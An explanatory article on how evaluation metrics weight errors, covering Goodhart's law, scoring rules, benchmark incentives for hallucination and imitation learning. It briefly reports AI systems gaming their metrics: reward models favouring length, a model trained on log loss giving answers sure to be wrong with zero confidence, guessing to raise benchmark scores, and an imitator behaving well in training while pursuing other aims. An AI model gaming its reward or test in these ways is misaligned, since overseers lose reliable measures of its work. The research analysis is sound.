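# Which differences an agent's evaluation metric counts, and how proxies part from the consequences that matter

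## What does it mean for a metric to weight a distinction?

An evaluation metric is a rule that assigns a number to an agent's behaviour or its results. Examples include examination marks in schools, waiting times in hospitals and benchmark scores in artificial intelligence. People use these numbers to judge an agent, choose between agents or train one. Every metric gives some differences between outcomes a lot of weight, some a little and some none. When those weights don't match the consequences of the differences, an agent can score well but do badly. Economists and social scientists described versions of this problem in the 1970s, and AI researchers have since tried to define it precisely.

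### The terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. One example is a program that sorts a medical practice's incoming messages into those that need an answer today and those that can wait. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, for instance "mark a message as urgent if it mentions chest pain". The true objective is what the people who set the metric care about, including later consequences. For the practice, this might be that patients get care in time and are well a year later. Nobody can measure that at the end of the day, so the practice uses a proxy, a metric that stands in for a true objective that nobody can measure or write down. One possible proxy is the share of messages on which the program agrees with an experienced nurse.

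A distinction is a difference between two behaviours or outcomes, such as sorting a report of chest pain correctly or wrongly. A metric may or may not register that difference. The weight of a distinction is how much the metric's value changes when one behaviour or outcome replaces the other and everything else stays the same. If one more wrong answer in a hundred lowers a score by one percentage point, the distinction between a right and a wrong answer has a weight of one point.

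A reward function is a metric that assigns a number to states, actions or outcomes, and training pushes a learning agent to raise that number. For example, it might give one point for each message put in the right pile and nothing for the others. Regret is how much worse an agent does on the true objective than it would have done by acting in the best available way. If the program's sorting delayed patients by ten hours in total and the best available sorting would have delayed them by two, the regret is eight hours. Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes behaviour towards a high score. Choosing the best of ten thousand programs applies much more of it than choosing the better of two.

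### A hundred cases

Suppose two programs sort the same 100 messages. Ninety-eight are routine, and a mistake on any of them does 1 unit of harm, perhaps by causing a short delay. The other 2 are critical, and a mistake on either does 200 units of harm.

| | Routine cases right (of 98) | Critical cases right (of 2) | Accuracy | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 97 | 0 | 97% | 1 + 400 = 401 |
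| Agent B | 88 | 2 | 90% | 10 |

A is seven points more accurate than the other program but forty times worse on cost. If these two programs are the only options, a practice that picks A for its accuracy incurs a regret of 391.

Plain accuracy has weights even though it looks like a simple count. If an agent makes *r* routine errors and *k* critical ones, its accuracy in percent is 100 − *r* − *k*, while the cost is *r* + 200*k*. Accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, whereas the cost weights a critical error 200 times as heavily as a routine one. Only this ratio matters for ranking agents, since multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged. So anyone who ranks programs by accuracy is treating a critical error as exactly as bad as a routine one.

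If a critical error counts *w* times as much as a routine one, A's weighted error total is 1 + 2*w* and B's is 10, so the two are equal at *w* = 4.5. Anyone who thinks a critical error is at least five times as bad as a routine one should choose B, and need not settle whether the right figure is 50 or 200. A metric's weights can often be quite rough and still rank the options correctly, but equal weights are too far off here.

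The score itself can also weight each case by the harm a mistake on it would cause, using the same record of right and wrong answers. The batch is then worth 98 + 400 = 498 points. A earns 97 of them, or 19.5%, and B earns 488, or 98%.

Weights need not be constant either. A pass mark gives an error a large weight near the threshold and none elsewhere. Suppose the practice accepts any program with an accuracy of at least 90%. A could make seven more errors and still be accepted, so one more changes nothing. B is exactly at the pass mark, so one more routine error would exclude it.

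### Three ways for the weights to go wrong

In the example, accuracy counts critical errors but gives them the wrong weight. This fault is the easiest to fix, because the record already shows which cases were critical and only the weights need to change.

A second fault is to give a distinction no weight. Suppose one program, when unsure, passes the message to a nurse with a note of its doubts, while another guesses silently. If the practice records only the final pile, reweighting its records cannot reveal the difference, and the practice has to start collecting new data. Zero weight is also a special case under optimisation, as the theorems on omitted features make precise. The line between the two faults depends somewhat on how one describes the distinction. Replacing one of A's critical errors with a routine one does not change its accuracy, so one could equally say that accuracy gives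 no weight to the *kind* of error. For repairing the metric, this matters less than whether the necessary data exist.

Third, a metric may have the right weights but measure the distinction with error. Suppose the practice scores programs by true cost, but the person who checks the sorting overlooks each critical error half the time. With probability one quarter, the checker overlooks both of A's critical errors, so A's recorded cost is 1 and it beats B. Checking many batches corrects this, since A's recorded cost averages 201 against B's 10. A would still score better on accuracy, however many batches the practice scored. If the checker overlooked *every* critical error, the mistake would not average out, and it would have the same effect as giving critical errors a weight of zero.

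### Observing with a metric and acting on it

All three faults are present even when people only watch a number. A manager who reads "97%" on a report has a false picture of A, but her reading it doesn't change how either program behaves. Once she installs A because of that figure, the fault in the metric's weights harms patients.

When a metric is used for training, its weights also shape the agent itself. Suppose a program makes ten routine errors and gets both critical cases wrong, giving it an accuracy of 88% and a weighted error of 410. There is time to fix either the routine errors or the critical ones. Fixing the routine errors raises accuracy to 98% and lowers the weighted error to 400. Fixing the critical ones raises accuracy only to 90% but lowers the weighted error to 10. Training on accuracy favors fixing the routine errors, even though that reduces the weighted error by 10 instead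 of 400.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise the difference between watching and acting. A regulator, meaning whoever controls the system, has a goal that assigns a value *G*(*s*) to each state *s* of the world. The regulator doesn't know enough to act on *G*, so it acts on a proxy *M*(*s*) and permits only states in which *M* reaches some threshold *c*, which creates selection pressure. They call a measure a "metric" only if someone uses it to make decisions, and they define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation.

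Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for monetary aggregates (totals of the money in circulation, under various definitions) to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the aggregate that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, the first reference to the law was in his paper for the bank's conference in Sydney in July 1975.

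*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account apparently by Goodhart himself, describes the remark as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation. It acknowledges that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relationships anyway. The version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is a stronger claim than the monetary episode can support.

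Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion in the same decade from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his cases was the police "clearance rate", the proportion of crimes solved. Departments under pressure to raise it could delay recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. People who read a corrupted indicator are misinformed, and the distorted process also harms people who may never have heard of the indicator.

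### Four ways in which a measure fails under optimisation

Neither law explains the mechanisms involved. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on Garrabrant's earlier list, distinguish four, which often occur together.

**Regressional.** A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest proxy values selects for large errors as well as for large amounts of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate may not be the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact metric, although in their simple model, selecting on a noisy proxy still raises the goal, by less than the score suggests. Some of what Goodhart saw may have been of this kind, because a central bank that chooses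 the aggregate with the steadiest record is partly selecting for luck that won't continue.

In an **extremal** failure, selecting for high values leads into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so its readings no longer track the damage the wind does. Sometimes the relationship was only ever approximate, as when a straight line fits a short stretch of a curve, and sometimes it was correct but the world behaves differently past some boundary. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal failure to extrapolating beyond one's data and regressional failure to interpolating within them, and considers extremal failures harder to foresee.

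The failure is **causal** when the regulator's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal. An energy company measures wind speeds, finds a promising district and fills it with windmills, which slow the wind. The company may have understood the original relationship, but its intervention changed it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example from language models, in which longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward function learned from people's judgements may then use length as a sign of quality, and training on it would produce longer answers that are no better.

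In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals responds to the metric. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras and kill them for the reward, though Manheim and Garrabrant call the history doubtful. Here the regulator's incentive gives people a reason to raise the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from a second case, in which an agent already has a different aim and arranges matters so that the regulator's selection will serve it. They place Campbell's law closest to the second case.

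In the adversarial case, a larger weight on an input gives people more reason to fake it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who fits a prediction formula, such as a credit score, to honest past data and then publishes it. Applicants can inflate any input, at a cost that rises with the square of the inflation. If an input has weight *β* and *c* measures how costly it is to fake, an applicant does best to inflate it by *β*/*c*, which raises the predicted outcome by *β*²/*c*. Doubling a weight therefore doubles the faking and quadruples the resulting error. Under these assumptions every applicant inflates by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, and a statistician who knows the costs can subtract the excess. The applicants still bear the cost of manipulation that gains them nothing. And if some people can fake an input at lower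 cost than others, subtracting the same amount from everyone won't correct the scores.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original version of the fourfold list, finds "adversarial" too broad to be a very useful category and doubts that the original law covered the regressional case. The second objection seems historically fair, because Goodhart was describing people and institutions that changed their behaviour, and a noisy measurement can produce the regressional case without any such change. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that their categories do not match the original discussions. The regressional case still belongs on the list for someone who has to repair a metric, because more precise measurement reduces it but does little to stop people from breeding cobras to collect a bounty.

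The list also leaves open how much harm to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the metric further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often that discrepancy is very large.

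## Which errors do common scores for predictions count most?

Each common score for yes-or-no predictions is an average of regret over many possible decisions. The scores differ in which decisions they count most, and these weights can be calculated exactly. The same arithmetic shows why right-or-wrong tests reward language models for guessing.

### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose the medical practice's program now gives each message a probability of being critical, and the practice marks the message urgent if that probability is high enough. Marking a routine message urgent is a false alarm, and leaving a critical one in the ordinary pile is a miss. Scale the harms of the two errors to add up to 1, so that a false alarm does *c* units of harm and a miss does 1 − *c*, and call *c* the cost ratio. In the earlier example a false alarm did 1 unit of harm and a miss did 200, so *c* was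 1/201, or about 0.5%.

If a message has probability *p* of being critical, marking it urgent has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*c*, and leaving it has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *c*). The first is smaller whenever *p* is greater than *c*, so the best threshold is *c*. The practice should therefore mark a message urgent if its chance of being critical is more than 0.5%. This assumes that the program is calibrated, so that, for example, about 20% of the messages it gives a 20% probability are critical.

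In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use this set-up, which derives from a 1922 model of weather warnings, to work out what common scores measure. They compare each forecaster with one that makes no errors, so the regret *R*(*c*) is the average loss from errors when the threshold is *c*.

Accuracy is the simplest case. At *c* = 1/2 every error costs one half, so regret is half the error rate and accuracy equals 1 − 2*R*(1/2). Accuracy therefore counts one cost ratio and ignores all the others. In prostate cancer screening, Flores and colleagues point out, this amounts to treating erectile dysfunction, a side effect of treatment, as half as bad as death. (Patients who do have cancer also bear the side effect if doctors treat them, so a miss costs the difference between the two.)

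### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average, over all cases, of the squared difference between the forecast probability *s* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. We can see which decisions the score counts by imagining many people who use the same forecast, with cost ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1.

If the event does not happen, everyone with a cost ratio below *s* has raised a false alarm, and each has a regret of *c*. The average regret over the crowd is the integral of *c* from 0 to *s*, which is *s*²/2. If the event does happen, everyone with a cost ratio above *s* has missed it and has a regret of 1 − *c*, which averages (1 − *s*)²/2 over the crowd. The Brier score for the same forecast is *s*² in the first case and (1 − *s*)² in the second, so it is twice the average regret. The main text of Flores and colleagues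 omits the factor of 2, but the proof in their appendix includes it. The factor does not change which of two forecasters scores better.

Log loss is −ln *s* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *s*) if it doesn't. The same calculation produces it when the crowd's weight on each cost ratio *c* is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)). When the event doesn't happen, the factor *c* cancels, leaving the integral of 1/(1 − *c*) from 0 to *s*, which is −ln(1 − *s*). The weight is 4 at *c* = 1/2 and about 101 at *c* = 1%, so log loss gives more weight to decisions in which one kind of error is far worse than the other.

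The Brier score and log loss can rank two mistakes in opposite order. If an event happens, having forecast 10% instead of 50% raises the Brier score by 0.56 and log loss by 1.61. Having forecast 0.1% instead of 1% raises the Brier score by only 0.018 but log loss by 2.30. The second change hardly matters to someone deciding whether to buy a raincoat, but it could be the more serious of the two for someone insuring a dam.

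Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. This is because an honest probability leads each person in the crowd to the decision with the lowest expected cost, so it also gives the lowest average cost, whatever the mix of cost ratios. Propriety doesn't guarantee that the mix suits any particular user.

The two message-sorting programs show how unsuitable it can be. They break even when a critical error counts 4.5 times as much as a routine one, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 2/11, or about 18%. B is better only below that ratio. If their yes-or-no answers are read as forecasts of 100% and 0%, A has the better Brier score, 0.03 against B's 0.10, because more than four fifths of the crowd have cost ratios above 18%. Yet B is better for a practice whose own ratio is 0.5%.

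### AUC and the model's own costs

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every forecast leaves it unchanged, although many decisions based on those forecasts would change.

AUC also depends on average regret. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, AUC = 1 − R / (2π(1 − π)), where R is the average regret and π is the share of positive cases. The average is taken over the model's own forecasts, with each forecast treated as a cost ratio. If a model gives most patients a risk near 2%, its AUC mostly reflects decisions with *c* near 2%, while the AUC of a model with more spread-out forecasts reflects a different set of decisions.

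Hand objected that the model then determines how much each kind of error matters. Training a model to estimate how likely cancer is doesn't show how bad it would be to miss a case. Flores and colleagues add that missing a rare outcome often does more harm than missing a common one.

The objection is weaker when resources are fixed. Suppose a hospital has *K* intensive-care beds and *P* patients who need one, and a model picks *K* patients, *T* of whom need a bed. It makes *K* − *T* false alarms and *P* − *T* misses. If each false alarm has weight *c* and each miss has weight 1 − *c*, the total loss is *cK* + (1 − *c*)*P* − *T*. The first two terms are the same for every model, so the best model has the largest *T* whatever the value of *c*, and only the ranking of patients matters. Flores and colleagues recommend AUC for cases like this when nobody knows *K* in advance, but consider it a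 poor fit when each decision is made independently.

### Decision curves and the dispute over the Brier score

In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, another way for medical statisticians to account for the consequences of errors. The analyst plots a model's net benefit at each threshold *c* a doctor might use. Net benefit is the share of all patients who are true positives, minus the share who are false positives multiplied by *c*/(1 − *c*). At a threshold of 10%, a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

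Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared the two approaches in four common clinical scenarios and judged the Brier score's result inappropriate in each. Flores and colleagues reproduced the simulation with a million cases, 20% of them positive, and some of their results are below. A highly sensitive test misses few sick people, and a highly specific one raises few false alarms.

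| Test | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score for 5–20% only (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Highly specific | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Everyone positive | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Everyone negative | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

On the ordinary Brier score, declaring everyone healthy looks twice as good as using the highly sensitive test. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 5% risk of disease would rightly disagree. The Brier score averages over users with different thresholds for acting, and most of them would want far more certainty than these patients would.

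Flores and colleagues still average over users with different cost ratios, but their bounded Brier score includes only ratios between two limits, *a* and *b*. To compute it, one raises every forecast below *a* to *a*, lowers every forecast above *b* to *b*, takes the Brier score, subtracts the score that perfect forecasts would get after the same treatment, and divides by *b* − *a*. Two forecasts below *a* then score the same, as they should, since no user in the range would act on either. In the last column of the table, the highly sensitive test ranks first and "everyone negative" last. If the same averaging is applied to the message-sorting programs, with *c* ranging from 0 to 10%, A's errors give a loss of 2 − *c* and B's a loss of 10*c*. These average 1.95 and 0.5, so B does better.

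Using the bounded score mostly means accepting Assel and colleagues' point, since it discards the thresholds they objected to. It adds a way to average across thresholds when doctors disagree within a plausible range. Someone still has to choose the range, the forecasts have to be usable as probabilities, and the method assumes that the burden of treatment is the same whether or not the patient is ill. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* advises comparing Brier scores only within one population and adding net benefit or a decision curve to judge clinical usefulness, which seems sensible whichever side one takes.

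The choice of score can change which model a clinic would pick. Guidelines for preventing breast cancer recommend the drug tamoxifen above a risk threshold that has varied between 1.66% and 3%. Flores and colleagues used data from American screening programmes to compare four models, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model was the worst on the ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three. Between 1.66% and 3% it was the best, with a bounded Brier score about 18% lower than the others. A clinic that used the ordinary score would therefore have rejected the model best suited to its decision, although this is only one dataset and the model had been tuned for that range.

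Few machine-learning researchers choose their scores this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, about 56% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61% did at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 79% reported AUC. Fewer than 15% of papers overall, and fewer than 5% at ICML, reported proper scoring rules. A check with a second model confirmed the pattern, though people checked only a handful of papers. The second model's results also suggested that most of these papers concern decisions that stand alone and so call for other scores. That claim has weaker support, and Flores and colleagues left it out of their summary because it took more complex reasoning.

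### When a model can say "I don't know"

A language model can answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or decline to answer. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. An error and an "I don't know" score the same, so a model with even a 1% chance of being right raises its expected score by guessing. This is the zero-weight fault described in the previous section. It also affects training, because developers choose data and methods partly by these scores.

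Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading answers strictly right or wrong helps explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which admitting ignorance may still score below a passable answer that contains a falsehood. They also show that a model trained to predict text will make some errors of this kind even if its training data contain none.

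*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes far more errors. It answers almost every question and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer.

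Their remedy is to choose a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, while a correct answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. Answering pays only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for *t* = 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for the middle case, which is a slip.)

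The threshold *t* works like the doctor's threshold. A wrong answer is a false alarm, and declining a question the model would have got right is a miss, so *t* reflects how much false alarms count relative to misses. For a classifier that must say yes or no, accuracy sets *t* at one half, which counts the two errors equally. If a model may decline, accuracy sets *t* at zero because it penalizes a wrong answer no more than declining.

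India's JEE engineering entrance exam has used penalties of this kind, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to add them to widely watched benchmarks, rather than to separate hallucination tests, and to state the penalty in the question. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best when it is harsh and a bold model when it is mild. If the penalty is stated, the same model can score best at every penalty level, and testers can check whether it declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. With stated penalties, GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini.

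The 2026 version also tests whether such scoring would favour a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers conflict. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the safeguard reduced errors for all four models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who follows an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. Kalai and colleagues report that stated penalties make the safeguard worth adopting.

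Few benchmarks seem to have adopted this approach so far. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a recent "net score", which awards 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error, and so sets *t* at 50% for every question. They consider this better than no penalty but not suitable in every case, because an invented meaning for an acronym does little harm compared with an invented weight limit for a lift. Ideally the penalty would match the harm, but they think this is impractical because harm depends on the application and the user. Stating an arbitrary penalty avoids the need to measure harm, but a model that declines to answer when told of a penalty in a test may still guess when a user mentions none.

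Such penalties raise other difficulties when developers use them as training rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) objects that each fixed penalty produces a model with one level of caution. For instance, the TruthRL method deducts 1 point per error, which again means a threshold of 50%, and the Reinforced Hesitation method trains a separate model for each penalty. However, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

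Replacing fixed penalties with a proper scoring rule for a model's reported confidence can fail badly if the model is trained on that rule alone. In one experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model trained only on log loss reached a near-perfect Brier score while its accuracy fell from about 9% to zero. The likely reason is that proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts of events the forecaster can't control, whereas a model that chooses its own answer can get a perfect score by giving one that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

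### Averages over the globe

A score can average over places as well as cost ratios. Developers of machine-learning weather models often report an average error over the whole globe, which counts a square kilometre of the central Pacific as much as one of the North Sea. Oceans cover 71% of the planet, so if a model's error starts out equal everywhere, then falls by 2% over the oceans and rises by 4% over land, its global average error still falls by about 0.3%.

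For a wind-farm operator, the size of an error in forecast wind speed matters less than where it falls on the turbine's power curve. A turbine might reach full output at 12 metres per second and shut down for safety at 25. Below 12, output rises roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so a forecast of 12 when the wind turns out to be 11 overstates output by about 23% of capacity. A forecast of 14 when the wind is 13 still predicts the right output, but a forecast of 24.5 when the wind reaches 25.5 predicts full output from a turbine that has shut down. Squared error in wind speed penalizes all three forecasts equally because each is off by 1 metre per second.

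An equal average is a poor basis for choosing a weather model for one wind farm, but it is defensible for a general-purpose model. No single set of weights suits both shipping companies and farmers, and today's weather over the Pacific affects next week's weather over North America.

### Whether models converge or diverge

Whether cheap AI models are catching up with expensive ones can also depend on the choice of metric, even though the question looks purely empirical. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare developers whose spending on computing power grows exponentially with developers on a fixed budget, who still benefit from better chips and algorithms. They prove that on any metric with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing, provided that more computing power never lowers the score. This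 happens because both scores rise towards the same ceiling. On a metric without a limit, the gap closes only if the metric grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power (given some regularity in how the metric grows).

The same models can show both patterns. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and a model fails if it gets any step wrong. The expensive model errs on 0.1% of steps and the cheap one on 1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed 99% and 90% of the time. They succeed half the time on tasks of about 693 and 69 steps. If both cut their error rates by a factor of ten, the gap in success rates on the ten-step task shrinks from about 9 percentage points to about 1, while the gap in the length of task they complete half the time grows from 624 steps to more than 6,000.

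Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. In their simplified projection, the gap in task length keeps widening, while the gaps in success on tasks of four minutes, one hour and four hours eventually close. The proof concerns the long run, so even on a limited metric the leader may first pull further ahead. It also assumes that fixed-budget developers keep sharing in general progress, which could slow if leading companies keep their discoveries secret.

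Neither metric is wrong. A programmer who hands over short jobs and checks each one gains little from the expensive model once success is near 100%, but one who wants to delegate ever longer projects keeps benefiting from it. The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to restrict chip exports. Restrictions only delay a rival if the government fears a capability that is fully present once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through making a weapon, but they may preserve a lasting lead if the danger keeps growing with capability.

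## Why can an agent imitate or predict well and still fail at what matters?

Developers often train an agent to copy a person or to predict what will happen next. If the agent did this perfectly, it wouldn't matter how the training metric weighted different errors, because there would be none. Real agents do make errors, and the metric's weighting determines which ones remain after training.

Suppose a model makes two kinds of error, of sizes *e*₁ and *e*₂, and training minimises *w*₁*e*₁² + *w*₂*e*₂², with both weights above zero. A model that can bring both errors to zero will do so whatever the weights are. But suppose the model is too small for that, and its two errors always add up to 1. The sum is then lowest when *e*₁ = *w*₂/(*w*₁ + *w*₂). Equal weights leave an error of 0.5 of each kind, while weights of 9 and 1 leave errors of 0.1 and 0.9. If the second kind of error is the one that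 hurts people, training with those unequal weights makes the harmful error nine times as large as the other.

### A robot that can only stack slowly

Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. This is appealing because the system should never do anything the user wouldn't do, which would rule out most catastrophes. Christiano thinks some objections are easy to answer. For instance, if people are bad at a task, the system can copy a person who has help from another AI. He takes more seriously the objection that a machine may be unable to copy a person exactly, even if it is better than people at many things, and that it is then unclear what the best imitation would be.

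In Christiano's example, a person shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person would. The person would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully. Christiano points out that under many natural definitions of imitation, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time.

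He names three such definitions and gives enough numbers to calculate each one. Let *f* be the share of trials in which the robot fails.

The simplest definition is the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing in a given trial. The robot's slow successes never match anything the person does, so the two match only when both fail, which happens with probability 0.05*f*. This probability is highest, at 5%, when the robot always fails.

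The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The divergence from robot to human is the sum, over every outcome the robot produces, of the robot's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the robot's probability and the human's. A robot that always fails gets ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the human probability of that outcome is zero. The divergence from human to robot is always infinite, because the robot never stacks quickly. If the robot had a tiny fixed chance of stacking quickly, this version would also be lowest when the robot failed the rest of the time.

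In the third definition, a distinguisher sees one trial, which is equally likely to come from the person or the robot, and guesses which of them produced it. A quick success must be the person's and a slow one the robot's, so the distinguisher is unsure only when the trial is a failure.

| Robot's failure rate | Chance of a match | KL divergence, robot to human | Distinguisher's accuracy | Distinguisher's log loss |
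|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 3.0 | 97.5% | 0.101 |
| 50% | 2.5% | infinite | 97.5% | 0.084 |
| 5% | 0.25% | infinite | 97.5% | 0.035 |
| 0% | 0% | infinite | 100% | 0 |

Christiano says that the robot and the person are hardest to tell apart when the robot always fails, but this depends on how we score the distinguisher. If the robot fails at least as often as the person, who fails 5% of the time, the best guess after any failure is "robot", and the distinguisher is wrong only about the person's failures. Its accuracy is therefore 97.5% for every robot failure rate from 5% upwards, so training the robot to lower that accuracy would not favor any of these rates over another. Log loss, which averages over decisions that weight the two kinds of error differently, also depends on how uncertain the distinguisher is after a failure. It keeps rising as the robot fails more often, so a robot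 trained to raise it would always fail.

All these metrics count a slow success as completely different from a quick one, although the person barely minds the difference. If a metric recorded only whether the blocks ended up stacked, a robot that always stacked them slowly would match the person 95% of the time. KL divergence would still be best for a robot that failed in exactly 5% of trials, as the person does. To fix a metric this way, someone has to know which distinction to drop.

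The problem arises even if the robot can sometimes work quickly. Suppose it succeeds with the quick method one time in ten and knocks the blocks over the other nine. It then matches the person in 14% of trials, so this metric ranks it above a robot that stacks the blocks slowly but succeeds every time.

Something loosely similar may happen when a language model imitates an expert's writing. The expert states exact dates because she knows them, and she rarely writes "I'm not sure of the year". A model that doesn't know a date can still copy her confident sentences. Here too, the most useful behaviour for the weaker agent, in this case admitting uncertainty, is one that the stronger agent seldom shows.

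### Meeting halfway

Christiano proposed a remedy, "meeting halfway", in which the person changes how they do the task so that the machine can copy it. The remedy is a game between a human (Hugh), a machine (Arthur) and a learned classifier (Eva). Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to look like Arthur. Arthur tries only to look like Hugh. Eva guesses which of them produced a given result, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, and Arthur gets the opposite score.

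With the blocks, Eva soon learns that quick stacks come from Hugh, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds. Arthur can now look like Hugh by stacking slowly. Failing no longer helps him, because in this game Hugh never fails. Once Arthur stacks the blocks every time, Eva can do no better than chance.

The scheme therefore changes the demonstration but not the metric. Nobody has to specify what counts as success, and Arthur never searches for high-scoring outcomes, so he has less opportunity to find a harmful way of getting a high score. Hugh still makes all the decisions about how to do the task.

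The game works only if Eva can tell success from failure. Otherwise Arthur could fail without giving himself away. There must also be some way of doing the task that both Hugh and Arthur can use. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to cross a room from the game, although each of them could cross it alone.

Hugh also has to understand what Eva has learned. In a video game, Eva might notice that only Hugh collects a certain star. An agent trained to pass as human could then score badly because it spends its time chasing stars it can't collect, even if it could otherwise play as well as Hugh. Hugh can avoid this by not collecting stars, but he first has to discover that Eva is using them to tell him from the agent. That is harder if Eva is a large neural network than if she is a short list of coefficients.

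Christiano later said that he mostly had in mind imitation of an "amplified" agent, meaning a person who works with the help of AI assistants. This demonstrator is by design far more capable than the learner, so the learner cannot copy it exactly. This narrows the argument somewhat, because a system that copies ordinary people at tasks it does about as well as they do makes fewer errors, and how those errors are weighted matters less.

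Whether imitation is safe is a separate dispute. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine and reject six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. One is that such a system might behave well in training while pursuing other aims. None of the six concerns block-stacking, and the paper's conclusion is compatible with that example, because a robot that always knocks over its blocks fails at its task without threatening humanity.

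An imitator that does only what people sometimes do may still do those things far more often than they do. A surgeon might make a fatal slip once in a thousand operations. An imitator that made the same slip every time would have a KL divergence from the surgeon of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9. One that operated safely by a method the surgeon never uses would have an infinite divergence. The same arithmetic applies to KL limits on how far an agent may depart from a base policy.

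### Predicting the world in order to plan

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent uses this model to simulate many sequences of actions, then carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Researchers usually train the model to maximise likelihood, the probability it gave to what actually happened, which is the same as minimising log loss.

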